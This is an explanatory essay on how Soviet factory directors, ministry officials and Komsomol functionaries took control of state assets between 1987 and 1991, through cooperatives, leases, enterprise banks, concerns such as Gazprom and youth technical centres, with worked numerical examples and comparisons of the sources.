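# The seizure of Soviet state assets by officials as an institutional bank run

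## Who controlled Soviet state property, and what changed after 1986?

Between 1987 and 1991, factory managers and officials of the Soviet ministries, the Communist Party and its youth league took control of state assets they had only administered. They acted on their own initiative, before any government had a programme for selling state property, so economists call the process spontaneous privatization. The political scientist Steven Solnick compared it to a bank run, in which depositors who doubt a bank hurry to withdraw their money because the bank may run out of money before latecomers reach it. Solnick argued that Soviet officials began to doubt that Moscow could still enforce its claims to state assets, which gave each official reason to take the assets he administered before others took theirs.

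Whether the comparison to a bank run is sound depends on what these officials already held and what had kept them from taking it for the previous fifty years.

### The chain of command

By the early 1930s the Soviet state had nationalised nearly all of the capital stock, collectivised agriculture and outlawed private ownership of the means of production. *The Economy of the USSR* (1990), by staff of the IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD, describes the resulting system. The Politburo, a small committee, ruled the Communist Party and through it the country. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up five-year and annual plans that fixed what the economy would produce and who would receive it. Branch ministries, each responsible for an industry, passed the plan down to their enterprises, and Gossnab, the supply agency, distributed most materials. Prices had little influence on these decisions.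 In this report, "the centre" means these all-Union authorities in Moscow, which claimed ownership of state assets and gave officials their orders.

The Party supervised industry in parallel with the ministries. Its Central Committee had departments for the separate branches of industry, and their staff telephoned, inspected and intervened. A Hoover Institution essay on the end of the Soviet system quotes a defence-industry official who complained that these people had "more authority and none of the responsibilities". Regional Party secretaries also intervened directly in local industry. Factories had both a Party organisation and a committee of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league. The Komsomol was a mass organisation with its own hierarchy, budget and property.

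The nomenklatura connected the two lines. The word means the list of posts that required the Party's approval to fill and, by extension, the people who held them, such as ministers, factory directors, Party secretaries and Komsomol leaders. The economic historian Mark Harrison puts the list at a million posts in Stalin's time. Harrison (2005) explains in *The Fundamental Problem of Command* that the nomenklatura was not fully unified, because every boss kept a smaller list of his own within it and expected loyalty from the people on it. Its members also wanted different things. The Hoover Institution essay divides them into planners, who issued instructions, and producers, who answered for the results and from 1931 onwards asked for more freedom. Ministries belonged to both groups.

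### One factory director

The director of a machine-tool plant in 1985, for example, received a production target, an allocation of steel and a sum for wages from his ministry, which expected lathes in return. In economic terms, the ministry was a principal, which delegates a task, and the director was its agent, who carries out the task and knows more about it than the principal does. The minister was in turn an agent of the leaders above him. Only the director and his foremen knew how fast the plant could really work and how much steel was in the storeroom, so the ministry had to rely on the director for the information it needed to check on him. Harrison found in the Soviet archives that officials at every level kept issuing decrees to subordinates who rarely did exactly as they were told, and that the reports they got back were distorted or incomplete.

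The director also holds control rights, meaning the power to decide how an asset is used, regardless of who legally owns it. He chooses which workshop gets the new equipment and which customer's order goes first. His ministry and the Party can overrule him, so his control is partial and depends on their consent, but he still has considerable power over the plant's daily operations.

A Soviet factory director did not own any of the plant he ran. *Spontaneous Privatization in the Soviet Union* (Johnson 1991) notes that Soviet citizens could own, sell and bequeath a country house, and could usually find a way to pass a rented city flat to their descendants. However, the 1977 constitution forbade them to use personal property to earn "income without work", and a factory could not be personal property at all. The director could not sell a lathe and keep the money, or leave the plant to his daughter.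 He lost his control rights when he lost the post. Officials could be punished even for using an enterprise's vehicles or machines for gain. On 23 May 1986 the leadership of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, set fines of up to 200 roubles for this (decree reprinted in *Istoriya sovremennoi Rossii*, a collection of documents on the period, Shakhrai and Klishas 2011).

### What tied him to the centre

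Harrison uses a small game to model why such a man obeyed, given how much he knew and how little his superiors could see. The principal advances a wage, *w*, and resources for the job. An agent who obeys earns *w*, and one who shirks earns *w* + *e*, where *e* is the effort he saves. The agent can also steal, by putting what he has received into a private deal with people outside the hierarchy. If *q* is his share of the proceeds and *p* is the probability that he collects it, theft is worth *pq* on average.

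Played once, the game always favours shirking over obedience. It changes when it repeats and the principal expels anyone who disobeys. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much the agent values a rouble next year against a rouble today. A career of obedience is then worth

*w* + δ*w* + δ²*w* + … = *w* / (1 − δ),

and the agent stays honest as long as this sum exceeds both *w* + *e* and *pq*. A director who values next year's salary at nine tenths of this year's (δ = 0.9) will turn down any theft worth less than ten annual salaries. If he values it at only half, two annual salaries will tempt him. The arithmetic is the same whether he is impatient by temperament or suspects that his post may not exist much longer.

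The centre influenced every term of the sum. It raised *w* by paying bonuses for performance and by giving higher salaries and privileges to those who advanced in the Party. Promotion made the later terms larger than the earlier ones, since an obedient agent could hope to become a principal himself. But there were always more candidates than vacancies. Stalin had created vacancies by purging incumbents and splitting ministries, and his successors had no comparable method. An agent who was dismissed lost the remaining terms of the sum. Under Stalin he could also be sent to forced labour, but after Stalin's death, Harrison writes, the credibility of punishment went into a long decline.

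The criminal law held down *p*. No court would enforce an illegal bargain, so a director who diverted steel had to trust his partners to pay him. Small, quick trades between friends survived, but most large or complicated ones did not. The authorities also punished selectively. A director who bartered illegally for the parts he needed to meet his plan could expect leniency, but one who enriched himself could not. As a result, many loyal managers had years of practice in unofficial trade. Most of Harrison's evidence comes from the Stalin era, so for the 1980s his model is more useful as a list of the supports that could fail than as a measurement of how strong each still was.

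### Two kinds of rouble

Enterprises paid wages in cash, and households spent the cash in shops. Enterprises paid each other through accounts at the state banks, using what Russians call *beznalichnye*, or non-cash, money. When a machine-tool plant sold a lathe to a tractor works, the bank reduced the tractor works' balance and increased the plant's.

The director could not spend his plant's balance freely, because branch ministries controlled the accounts and each fund had prescribed uses. Most importantly, as Johnson reports, he could not pay wages from the restricted accounts. A plant with a million idle roubles might therefore be unable to give a good fitter a raise. The leadership meant to keep this restriction. When it reorganised the banks in July 1987, it listed stronger control over spending on wages among their most important tasks.

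The barrier between account money and cash mattered because shops had too few goods and the state held their prices down. Between 1985 and 1987 the government's deficit rose from around 2.5 per cent of national output to more than 8.5 per cent, and money supply growth accelerated with it. Much of the new money stayed in enterprise accounts, where, as the IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD observed, it had little immediate effect on demand. A rouble in the plant's account was therefore worth much less to the director than a rouble in cash, so he gave up very little by spending account money on an acquaintance's new business. Anyone who found a lawful way to turn account money into cash could keep the difference, and cooperatives and enterprise-owned banks soon provided several.

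### The laws of 1986 to 1990

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became General Secretary of the Party in 1985, wanted to repair the planned economy, and the measures in the table below were meant to make its managers and workers more enterprising. The first, a law on individual labour, legalised private enterprise for practically the first time in sixty years, according to the Presidential Library's *The law "On self-employment" adopted*. It took effect in May 1987, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cooperatives, Law on*, and people who set up cooperatives soon outgrew its provisions. The Law on State Enterprise followed on 1 January 1988. Ericson, in *The New Enterprise Law*, found that it made bold promises but was full of gaps and contradictions.

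Published accounts disagree about several dates. The USSR Supreme Soviet's *Law on Cooperatives* (1988) is dated 26 May 1988. Johnson gives June, probably because *Pravda* printed the text on 8 June. The Hoover Institution essay gives March, which does not match the text. Johnson also dates the property law to March 1991, which is evidently a year late. Shakhrai and Klishas list it as law No. 1305-I of 6 March 1990, and the reference publisher EBSCO gives the same date.

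Leasing is harder to date because it began before there was a leasing law. Enterprises began signing leases with their ministries in 1988, and the government approved this by decree in April 1989. Parliament did not vote on the leasing law until that November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets OK Leasing to Private Firms*. The Hoover Institution essay refers to a "March 1989 law on leasing", which matches none of these dates.

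Johnson and Latsis disagree substantively about which enterprises could leave a ministry. Johnson writes that state enterprises could become independent of their ministries after August 1989. Latsis, in *Economic Reform in USSR*, limits this right to enterprises leased by their workforce. Other factories could leave only an amalgamation, a group of plants under joint management. Even that mattered, because some amalgamations were ministry subdivisions in disguise. The table follows Latsis, whose account is more specific.

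| Date | Measure or event | What it allowed or did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1986 | Law on Individual Labour Activity | Crafts and services by citizens and their families in their spare time; no hired labour; tax of up to 65 per cent | Presidential Library |
| 13 January 1987 | Decree on joint ventures | State enterprises could found companies with foreign firms if the body above them agreed | Shakhrai and Klishas |
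| 30 June 1987 | Law on State Enterprise | Enterprises drew up their own plans around state orders and kept part of their profit; the workforce elected the manager | Shakhrai and Klishas |
| 26 May 1988 | Law on Cooperatives | Three or more people could found a business that owned buildings and machines, issued shares and employed others | USSR Supreme Soviet |
| September 1988 | Abolition of the Central Committee's industrial departments | Ended the central Party apparatus's supervision of industry | Hoover Institution |
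| August 1989 | Amendments to the Law on State Enterprise | Enterprises could issue shares and form new associations; leased enterprises could leave their ministry | Latsis |
| 23 November 1989 | Law on leasing, in force from 1 January 1990 | A "work collective" could rent and run a state enterprise; the state remained the owner | Los Angeles Times |
| 6 March 1990 | Law on property | Private ownership of small factories and other businesses | EBSCO |
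| 8 August 1990 | Decree No. 790 on small enterprises | Small units with tax breaks, usually inside a state enterprise | Johnson |
| August 1991 | Failed coup | Senior officials tried to take power from Gorbachev and failed | Hoover Institution |
| 25 December 1991 | Dissolution | The Soviet flag came down from the Kremlin | Hoover Institution |

Much of these laws' effect depended on whose consent each step required. With a state factory's agreement, a cooperative could operate at the factory, use its premises and equipment under contract, and even acquire them. In practice, the director was the person best placed to give that agreement. The leasing law went further. Its "work collective" could consist of one or two managers, and the deputies struck out the veto that local and middle-level agencies had held over the transfer of state property to leaseholders.

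The director's dependence on his superiors loosened more slowly. The CIA's *"Restructuring" the Soviet Workplace* pointed out that the draft Law on State Enterprise still required "superior organs" to confirm an elected manager. In 1990 parliament withdrew the workers' right to elect him. State orders, the binding deliveries that replaced the old output targets, covered most industrial production in 1988 and 1989, and Gossnab still allocated most materials at official prices. The director did gain early discretion over his plant's money, including wages and bonuses. The four international organisations thought it was arguably a serious mistake to relax wage and financial controls while prices stayed fixed and loss-making enterprises could still count on rescue.

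None of these measures settled who owned the plant. Johnson, who drew on press reports and on interviews at Soviet firms in 1990 and 1991, found overlapping and even contradictory claims to almost every enterprise in the country. Managers and lower-level officials were using the confusion to take control rights for themselves, and most of what they did was not illegal.

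## How did managers and ministries take control of state enterprises?

A director who wanted control of part of his plant usually set up a new organisation inside or beside it, moved machines, goods or money to that organisation by contract, and made sure that he or his allies ran it. He rarely sought legal ownership, which usually stayed with the state. The five main arrangements were cooperatives, leases, small enterprises, joint-stock companies and banks.

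### Cooperatives inside the plant

*What about the Workers?*, by Clarke, Fairbrother and colleagues, describes the usual procedure. A director assigned the machines of one workshop to a cooperative and sold it raw materials. The cooperative sold part of its output back to the plant, which needed it for its obligatory deliveries, and sold the rest on the open market. Current or former managers of the plant, or their representatives, typically ran the cooperative, and its workers came from the plant. Some cooperatives used the machines only between shifts and at weekends, while others took over everything a workshop did. A cooperative needed the director's agreement above all, but it also had to register, which let officials obstruct it or ask for a bribe.

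Wage limits gave managers one reason to use cooperatives. In *Present at the confusion*, Nellis (2016) draws on his notes from a World Bank mission that interviewed Soviet officials and managers in September and October 1990. They told him that if a state enterprise's wage bill exceeded a set average per worker, the state taxed away all of the excess. Cooperatives were exempt from this rule and paid on average at least double the state-sector wage. They also had an initial tax holiday, and the ministry could not take their profits. Managers could spend these profits on investment and higher pay, or on bonuses and commissions for themselves.

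At the Sverdlov machine-tool works in Leningrad, for example, a cooperative made small combined saws and lathes for home workshops. It bought its materials from the works and sold most of the finished goods back. According to the general director, its members earned more than the other workers and worked harder. He wanted to divide the whole works into cooperatives but could not get the inputs or the credit. He told Nellis that the state owned the enterprise and was a bad owner, but then said that he was the owner himself.

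A plant's building and machines still legally belonged to the state, but a manager was probably within his rights when he let a cooperative use them. Clarke and colleagues explain that the Law on State Enterprise gave a plant the right to possess, use and transfer its assets, and that Soviet planners valued a machine mainly by its contribution to physical output. As long as the plant made its deliveries, the state had lost nothing on paper, even if a cooperative used the plant's machines at night to earn a large profit.

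### What the price gap was worth

A cooperative could also profit without making anything. Suppose a plant makes 100 small lathes a month at a cost of 900 roubles each. The state price is 1,000 roubles, but private buyers will pay 3,000. (This is a cautious figure, since Nellis heard estimates that cooperatives charged three to five times the official price.) The plant delivers 80 lathes to the customers its ministry has named and sells the other 20, at the state price, to a cooperative whose members are the director, his deputy and the chief accountant. The cooperative spends 200 roubles transporting and selling each lathe.

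If *n* is the number of lathes, *m* the market price, *s* the state price and *c* the selling cost, the cooperative earns

*n*(*m* − *s* − *c*) = 20 × (3,000 − 1,000 − 200) = 36,000 roubles.

The plant earns a profit of 100 roubles on each lathe, or 10,000 a month. Its managers have therefore earned more than three times that from a fifth of its output. The plant's accounts look normal, because it has sold 100 lathes at the legal price for 100,000 roubles. The losers are the 20 customers who would otherwise have paid 1,000 roubles each and now pay 3,000 or go without.

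All of this income comes from the difference between *m* and *s*. If the government raised the state price to 2,800 roubles, the cooperative would earn nothing and the 36,000 roubles would go to the plant.

If the ministry has claimed all 100 lathes, the director must break a state order to divert any of them. Diversion is still profitable if the fine per lathe, *f*, is less than *m* − *s* − *c*, which is 1,800 roubles here. Even a larger fine might not deter him, because the plant would pay it while the cooperative kept the profit. According to Clarke and colleagues, some enterprises took supplies at state prices, used them to produce for the market and paid the fine for their unfilled state orders.

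Foreign trade offered much larger price differences. The Hoover Institution essay quotes an example from 1990 by the economist Anders Åslund. A Soviet operator could buy three tons of crude oil for one dollar, or for a packet of Marlboro cigarettes, and the same oil was worth 300 dollars on the world market. To sell it abroad, he needed an export licence from trade officials, and the essay presumes that he and the officials split the profit. The essay does not estimate how much oil was exported this way.

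### Leases and the right to buy

Ministries normally granted the leases, which could cover a whole plant. The Reductor gear works in Leningrad, which had 525 employees, shows how much a friendly ministry could give away. The plant closed in 1987 with a large deficit and a reputation for poor quality. In 1988 the Ministry of Machine Tool and Tool Industry leased it for 12 years to its whole staff, called the "workers' collective".

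The managers told Nellis that a ministry normally set the rent by adding together the book value of the assets, a percentage of the plant's profits and a charge for services such as utilities, then dividing the total by the number of years in the lease. For Reductor this would have come to about 500,000 roubles a year. Because the plant was in poor condition, the ministry charged 150,000 for the first two years, claimed no share of the profits and exempted the plant from tax for 24 months. It also gave Reductor a monopoly on its type of gear.

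Reductor doubled everyone's wages and cut its managerial staff by a quarter. Its managers claimed that quality had improved considerably and output had risen slightly. When the visitors asked why nobody was setting aside funds for future investment, the managers talked about keeping wages high. A collective that rents its machines has a reason to favor wages over investment, since it can raise its own pay by letting the state's equipment wear out. Despite its twelve-year lease, Reductor still depended on the ministry, which supplied its inputs and took all of its output at set prices.

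Some leases were meant to end in ownership. In 1990, managers at ZIL, a truck maker with 160,000 employees, planned to lease units of the enterprise to their workers, who would own a unit once their payments equalled the value of its assets. ZIL intended to use the assets' depreciated historical value, which greatly favoured buyers during inflation. A machine valued at 100,000 roubles in the accounts would still cost 100,000 after market prices had tripled, so the buyer would pay about a third of its current worth. Clarke and colleagues report that high valuations sometimes prevented buyouts in the early stages. By the end of 1991, inflation had reduced the real price of leased enterprises to almost nothing.

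Land was harder to obtain. The managers of the Three Mountains textile mill in Moscow wanted to lease the whole enterprise, which occupied 9.3 hectares of prime land on the Moscow River. They knew what the land was worth but did not expect the lease to include it.

### Small enterprises and joint-stock companies

A small enterprise was usually an autonomous unit inside a state plant. It could have up to 200 workers in industry or construction and up to 15 in retail trade. Johnson describes cases in which an outside entrepreneur persuaded a manager to accept such a unit. The entrepreneur was the more dependent party, because a new business could seldom buy materials for money. The plant gave him premises and supplies, and paid his initial costs out of account money it could not easily spend on anything else. Its managers also knew whom to trust in other factories. The plant could protect him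 from hostile officials, and Johnson thought large military enterprises were probably best at this. In return, the plant often received a share in the business, sometimes only by informal understanding.

Small enterprises had better tax terms than cooperatives, especially in consumer goods, so many cooperatives re-registered as small enterprises when the government tightened the rules on cooperatives in 1990. According to figures that Clarke and colleagues cite, the state owned 87 per cent of the small enterprises in Russia on 1 October 1991, and private owners had only 39.

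Turning an entire state enterprise into a joint-stock company required approval from the workforce and from either a ministry or the Council of Ministers. Most of the shares then went to other state enterprises, institutes, banks or ministries. Distributing shares among state bodies could still shift control of a factory from its ministry to its director. Suppose a tractor works becomes a company in which its ministry holds 40 per cent of the shares and three state-owned suppliers hold 20 per cent each. No private person owns any shares, but the ministry, which could previously give the director orders, now needs the vote of at least one supplier. The suppliers' directors may prefer to side with the director of the tractor works, who can send them tractors.

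Officials often joined managers in these takeovers. Johnson found that managers and their former superiors sometimes founded a company together, and that their organisations officially held the shares. The terms were extremely favourable to them, and many of the deals involved no initial cash payment. The participants took care not to break Soviet law.

These shareholdings also gave suppliers a reason to keep delivering to customers they partly owned, which mattered because courts could not reliably enforce contracts. McDonald's built its own supply chain for its Moscow restaurant but apparently gave its suppliers no share in the business, and they raised their prices after the restaurant's initial success.

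### Banks that lent to their owners

Enterprises first used cooperatives to get around the rule against paying wages from restricted accounts. A plant transferred account money to a cooperative, which could withdraw it as cash. The cooperative then returned the cash to the plant or made purchases on its behalf. A 1990 law banned this business, but by then the banks that had grown out of it had become joint-stock companies and could carry on.

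A bank allowed enterprises to move money into cooperatives on a larger scale. Imagine that a machine-tool plant and four of its suppliers each put a million idle roubles into a new bank. The bank lends two million to cooperatives at the five plants, and the cooperatives pay wages with the money. The five directors do not need their ministries to approve the loan, because they or their colleagues sit on the bank's board. The bank's shares belong to state enterprises, so in law the money has never left state ownership.

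Clarke and colleagues report that around half of all lending by commercial banks went to the enterprises that owned them. Some of the early banks grew out of Party and Komsomol funds instead. Johnson considered the enterprise banks effectively unregulated and thought they probably helped their owners evade taxes and wage controls. As related evidence, he cited the rise in bonuses and special payments from 25 per cent of workers' pay in 1980 to 42 per cent in 1990. The banks can explain at most part of that rise, because the Law on State Enterprise had already given directors more freedom over bonuses.

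### Whose agreement did a manager need?

Johnson finished his paper in June 1991, two months before the coup. He tried to work out who initiated the changes, who benefited and who lost. Managers initiated most of them, and often had a clear idea of what they wanted to do with their new autonomy. But a manager could usually free himself from the planning hierarchy only by allying with his immediate superiors.

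These superiors were useful because they knew the plant. A deputy minister in Moscow might see only a report that all deliveries had arrived, but the official directly above the director would notice that a fifth of the lathes were going to a cooperative. In the numerical example, the managers could pay that official 12,000 of their 36,000 roubles, give the workers 6,000, and keep 18,000. Johnson reports that a manager usually had to make side-payments to officials, workers and suppliers. He expected the main winners to be lower-level officials and managers, and the main losers to be higher officials who failed to create new organisations of their own.

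He was less certain about regional Party secretaries. They had always intervened in local industry, which he thought would probably help them. The Hoover Institution essay reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that they had lost their authority over the state officials who issued licences and distributed cheap goods.

Johnson acknowledged that the evidence was limited. He could not measure how much property had changed hands, and he wrote that even the participants did not yet know exactly who had gained. Some of his evidence came from interviews with managers, who had reason to present their motives favourably. His appendix contains a questionnaire for further interviews in Ukraine, with questions about who had supervised each firm in 1985, who held its shares, and whether the head of any cooperative or small enterprise had previously worked for it.

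In another study published later in 1991, which Clarke and colleagues rely on heavily, Johnson and Heidi Kroll reported an estimate of about 200 buyouts of leased enterprises, most of them initiated by management. Managers won their employees' cooperation by promising pay rises and job security. They usually borrowed the purchase price from a parent enterprise, a customer or a friendly bank, or relied on trade credit, so state enterprises kept some control over the firms they had helped to buy.

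Johnson's statement that spontaneous privatization was "not usually illegal" needs some qualification. Nellis (1990), in *Study of the Soviet Economy*, a memo he wrote at the end of the World Bank mission, considered much of the activity "of dubious legality". He had met a Mr Stryapin, who was building a plant in Leningrad to supply computers and controls to the machine-tool industry. Stryapin had sent Soviet workers to Finland to make products for sale in the West, and he bartered with foreign firms without telling the central authorities. He said he knew of no law covering many of his activities, and that where there were laws he was probably breaking them. When the visitors asked who owned the enterprise, Stryapin said he did not know.

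Stryapin had started the venture in 1988 with the support of his minister, Nikolai Panichev, whose ministry paid about a third of the cost. Four days after their first conversation, he met the World Bank team again. Panichev had just told him that the ministry would give him no more money, and the state's foreign trade bank was refusing further loans to any plant still under construction. Stryapin feared the project might collapse. Although he had gone further outside the rules than most managers, he still depended on his superiors.

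### From ministry to concern

Panichev's ministry was trying to survive as well. It supervised 317 enterprises and other units with 600,000 employees, but over two years it had cut its central staff from 1,450 to 500. Panichev told Nellis that he had studied General Motors, Ford and an Austrian state holding company as models, and that his officials now protected their enterprises' interests in dealings with the state. The more far-sighted ministry officials had realized that they would soon receive money only if factory managers found them useful.

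The Ministry of Metallurgy reacted differently. Its vice minister wanted to keep central planning and delay any conversion to joint-stock companies until all the laws were in place. The only reform he suggested was to let his enterprises raise their prices while the prices of their inputs stayed fixed.

An August 1989 amendment to the Law on State Enterprise gave officials who did want to adapt a new legal form, the concern. This was a business association, often a former ministry or part of one, run by the same officials. A ministry received its powers from the government and gave orders to enterprises, but a concern, on paper, received its powers from its member enterprises, which could leave. Enterprises joined because the concern could still help them obtain supplies and could preserve the industry's monopoly.

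The gas industry changed early from a ministry into a state concern, and Viktor Chernomyrdin ran it before and after the change. He had been gas minister since 1985. In July 1989 the government merged the oil and gas ministries to save money, and in August the gas division left the merged ministry and became the state concern Gazprom, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Russia's Huge Gazprom Struggles to Adjust to New Realities*. Gazprom's company history omits the merger and states only that the gas ministry became the concern. The company's biography, *Viktor Chernomyrdin*, credits him with the initiative. He chaired the concern's management committee from 1989 to 1992.

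*Huge Soviet Gas Industry Set for Participation, Major Expansion* (Belyi, 1991) gives a Gazprom official's account of how the concern worked. Its highest body was a council of the heads of its production, transport and processing enterprises and its research institutes, which met at least twice a year. Chernomyrdin was elected to his post. The member enterprises funded a central staff of 450, which handled daily business. The state contributed nothing to investment. In 1990 Gazprom produced 748 billion cubic metres of gas, 92 per cent of Soviet output and about 40 per cent of the world's.

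The heads of the gas enterprises thus gained a formal say over the organisation that supervised them, and Gazprom decided on the investments it funded itself. The state still regulated gas prices, and Gazprom's central dispatchers could still give binding instructions to every supplier and consumer. Ownership did not change. Belyi only proposed that Gazprom might become a joint-stock company, with the state holding most of the shares at first. President Yeltsin signed the decree for this conversion on 5 November 1992. Belyi was writing for a Western trade journal when Gazprom wanted foreign partners, so he had reason to emphasise its independence from the state.

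Gazprom may have been unusually cohesive because one pipeline network connected all its members. Concerns in other industries had less to hold them together. As the supply system failed, they could no longer guarantee materials to their members, and enterprises with valuable products began to leave and barter for themselves. Clarke and colleagues therefore argue that turning a ministry into a concern moved power from the ministry to the enterprises rather than just changing the ministry's name.

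### Theft or a response to shortage?

Much of this behaviour would have made sense even for a manager with no interest in enriching himself. By 1990 suppliers were ignoring Gossnab, the state supply agency, and demanding payment in goods. ZIL had to trade finished trucks for parts. A Moscow textile mill employed an experienced manager full-time to find inputs, mainly through barter. Johnson describes managers who brought their suppliers into a single joint-stock company because they had no other way to ensure deliveries. Others made long-term arrangements with collective farms to feed their workers. Johnson compares these combinations to those German firms formed during the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. He calls the new contracts rational given the prices of the time, but also writes that spontaneous privatization was often theft, because people gained control of state property without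 paying for it.

Nellis argued in his 1990 memo that the economic benefits far outweighed the social and political drawbacks. His notes from the same trip include some of the evidence he had heard. Vladimir Tikhonov, the head of the Union of Cooperatives, told him that a construction cooperative in Karelia with 600 workers produced output worth 20 million roubles, while a nearby state enterprise with 1,300 workers produced 11 million. The cooperative's output per worker was 3.9 times as high in roubles, but it could have achieved this without building more per worker if it charged three or four times the state price. Tikhonov said that the two organisations paid the same prices for inputs, but he did not say whether they charged the same prices for their work.

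Comparing these schemes by their effect on output seems more useful than comparing them by legal form. In the lathe example, the cooperative leaves output unchanged and gives its members money that customers would otherwise have kept. Reductor's staff leased and reopened a closed plant, but they also had a reduced rent, a tax exemption and a monopoly. Many schemes both increased output and transferred money to their participants. Nellis later concluded that people were privatizing the assets of state enterprises while the liabilities stayed with the state.

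### How much had changed hands by the end of 1991?

The Soviet state owned between 46,000 and 55,000 industrial enterprises in 1990, according to Nellis. Clarke and colleagues collected the following counts, many of them from Johnson and Kroll.

| Form | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives, all sectors | January 1990 | Just under 200,000; more than 80 per cent of cooperatives operated under state enterprises |
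| Leased industrial enterprises | End of 1989 | About 4 per cent of industrial enterprises |
| Leased industrial enterprises | 1 October 1991 | 11 per cent of industrial enterprises |
| Leased enterprises, all sectors | 1991 | 20,000, with 9 million employees |
| Buyouts of leased enterprises | 1991 | About 200 |
| Joint-stock companies | 1 August 1991 | 347, few of them industrial |
| Limited liability companies | 1 August 1991 | 793, few of them industrial |
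| Small enterprises, Russia only | 1 October 1991 | 10,696 |
| Commercial banks | Start of 1991 | 1,500, half of them founded by enterprises in one industry or by regional branches of state banks |
| Industrial ministries converted into concerns or associations | Mid-1991 | More than half |

Even with the lower estimate of 46,000 enterprises in total, the number on lease rose from about 1,800 to about 5,000 in less than two years. Joint-stock companies would have made up less than one per cent of that total. Cooperatives were numerous but small, and in mid-1990 they held only 1.4 per cent of the country's productive assets. At the start of 1992 Russia had 21,945 state industrial enterprises, including 3,042 on lease, and only 70 private ones. State enterprises still accounted for 96 per cent of industrial production. Clarke and colleagues conclude that other writers had greatly exaggerated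 the extent of private appropriation.

They are clearly right about legal ownership. Control is harder to measure, because a director could gain much of it while the statistics still listed his plant as an ordinary state enterprise, and a leased plant such as Reductor could still depend on its ministry for everything it bought and sold. The Hoover Institution essay cites surveys of officials and plant managers which found that by the end of 1989 enterprises were making most decisions themselves. But in October 1990 Nellis wrote that officials who believed their firms had become autonomous were mistaken, since directors could not yet freely dismiss workers, choose inputs or set prices. ZIL's managers told him that the state still chose the customers for almost all their trucks.

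These accounts are compatible if directors had gained control over some decisions but not others. Directors could place a workshop in a cooperative or put the plant's money into a bank long before they could openly charge a market price for a truck. Fixed prices limited what a state enterprise could earn but also made it profitable for its managers to sell through someone else.

The Soviet and Russian governments tried to regain control of the process in July 1991, when both parliaments passed privatization laws. *Privatization in Russia* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) dates the Russian law to 3 July. In the months after the failed coup of August 1991, most of the remaining industrial ministries turned themselves into concerns and associations, and leased enterprises began to privatize themselves on a large scale.

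## How did Komsomol and Party officials take their organisations' assets?

Komsomol officials could use simpler methods than factory directors to take assets, because in 1987 the youth league's leaders began to let local branches keep the money they raised. Factory directors had to use cooperatives, leases and banks because a ministry controlled the property they wanted.

### The league stops counting

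The Komsomol accepted people from the age of 14 and had roughly 40 million members in the mid-1980s. Moscow set membership targets, and local officials met them in the easiest way. Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, reports that by 1984 more than half of all new members were fourteen-year-olds. In July 1984 the Party publicly criticised how local branches enrolled people. Iurii Poliakov's 1985 novella about a district Komsomol committee, and the film that followed, prompted many hostile letters to the press.

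Criticism also came from inside the Komsomol. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Komsomol Diagnosis* describes branches with identical plans, identical meetings and "even identical shortcomings", and committees that grew ever more distant from ordinary members. It also says that in many places the primary organisations in individual workplaces and schools had almost no say in how the Komsomol used its funds.

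Viktor Mironenko, the new first secretary, changed the rules on both enrolment and money. In August 1986 he abandoned the membership targets, which freed local officials from quotas but also deprived Moscow of one measure of their performance. In April 1987 the league's Twentieth Congress announced new financial rules, which 56 large primary organisations tried first. The leadership extended the rules to the whole league over the next two years. By 1989, Solnick writes, each level's finances were almost completely isolated from the others'.

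Suppose the Komsomol branch at a large factory earned 50,000 roubles from a discotheque and a computer course. Under the old rules, higher committees decided how to use the money. Under the new rules, the branch could put it into another business, and the branch secretary could choose who ran that business. A branch that earned nothing could expect less help from above, so even a secretary uninterested in commerce had a reason to start trading. Officials in Moscow had less claim on the branch's money and knew less about where it went.

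Most Komsomol officials also had to leave their posts when they reached an age limit. In Harrison's model of obedience, the factory director who would turn down any theft worth less than ten annual salaries expected to keep his post indefinitely. A Komsomol secretary who discounted the future at the same rate, but had only three years left, would turn down only thefts worth less than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 salaries. The prospect of a Party or government career could make up the difference, but only while he expected that career to be worth having.

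### How a youth centre turned account money into cash

The most profitable Komsomol businesses grew out of the centres for the scientific and technical creativity of youth, known by their Russian initials as NTTM. The centres officially existed to let young engineers and programmers do contract work for enterprises. They had a commercial advantage because they could take payment in restricted account money and pay the people who did the work in cash.

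An example with invented figures shows how such a contract worked. A research institute has 100,000 roubles in an account that it cannot use for wages. Its director spends the money on a computer program from an NTTM centre. The centre hires a temporary team, most of whom already work at the institute, and pays them 80,000 roubles in cash. It gives 5,000 to the Komsomol committee that sponsors it and keeps 15,000. Whether the program is useful or nearly worthless, the institute's accounts show a lawful purchase, and its staff have received a bonus that the wage rules would have forbidden.

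The profit came from the difference in value between the two kinds of money. If people will give *r* account roubles for one cash rouble, then converting a sum *A* at face value creates a gain of

*A*(1 − 1/*r*).

With *r* = 2, the institute gives up account money worth 50,000 roubles in cash, and the team, the centre and the Komsomol committee receive 100,000 in cash between them. Nobody at the institute is worse off, but other shoppers are, because people now have another 100,000 roubles in cash to spend on the same goods at fixed prices.

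Trading in computers made the business grow much faster. Suppose the centre buys a personal computer for 25,000 roubles in cash from someone who has brought it back from abroad. It sells the machine for 50,000 account roubles to an institute, which pays readily because it can buy little else with them. The centre then converts the 50,000 into cash through work contracts like the one above, at a cost of 5 per cent if its own people make up the team. It now has 47,500 roubles, 1.9 times what it started with. After five such rounds, the original 25,000 has become about 620,000.

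The bank Menatep began in this trade. Its founder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was briefly a deputy secretary of the Komsomol in a Moscow district in 1987, and he imported computers through a Komsomol-authorised NTTM centre. The Moscow Times' *Bank Menatep's Rise and Fall* traces the bank's first capital to the years when Komsomol functionaries "were getting rich on their computer boom" and profiting from shortages of all kinds of goods. Former Komsomol officials in the Moscow city government helped Khodorkovsky when he moved into banking about two years later. In June 1991 the newspaper *Delovoi Mir* counted 18 commercial banks, two insurance companies, a trading house and about 30 other enterprises in the Menatep group.

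On this account, the Komsomol's permission to trade mattered more to Menatep than its cash. An ordinary citizen who sold computers to state institutes and paid people in cash risked prosecution, but a Komsomol centre could do so openly. When the centres became private businesses, the officials who ran them kept that privilege, the customers and the profits.

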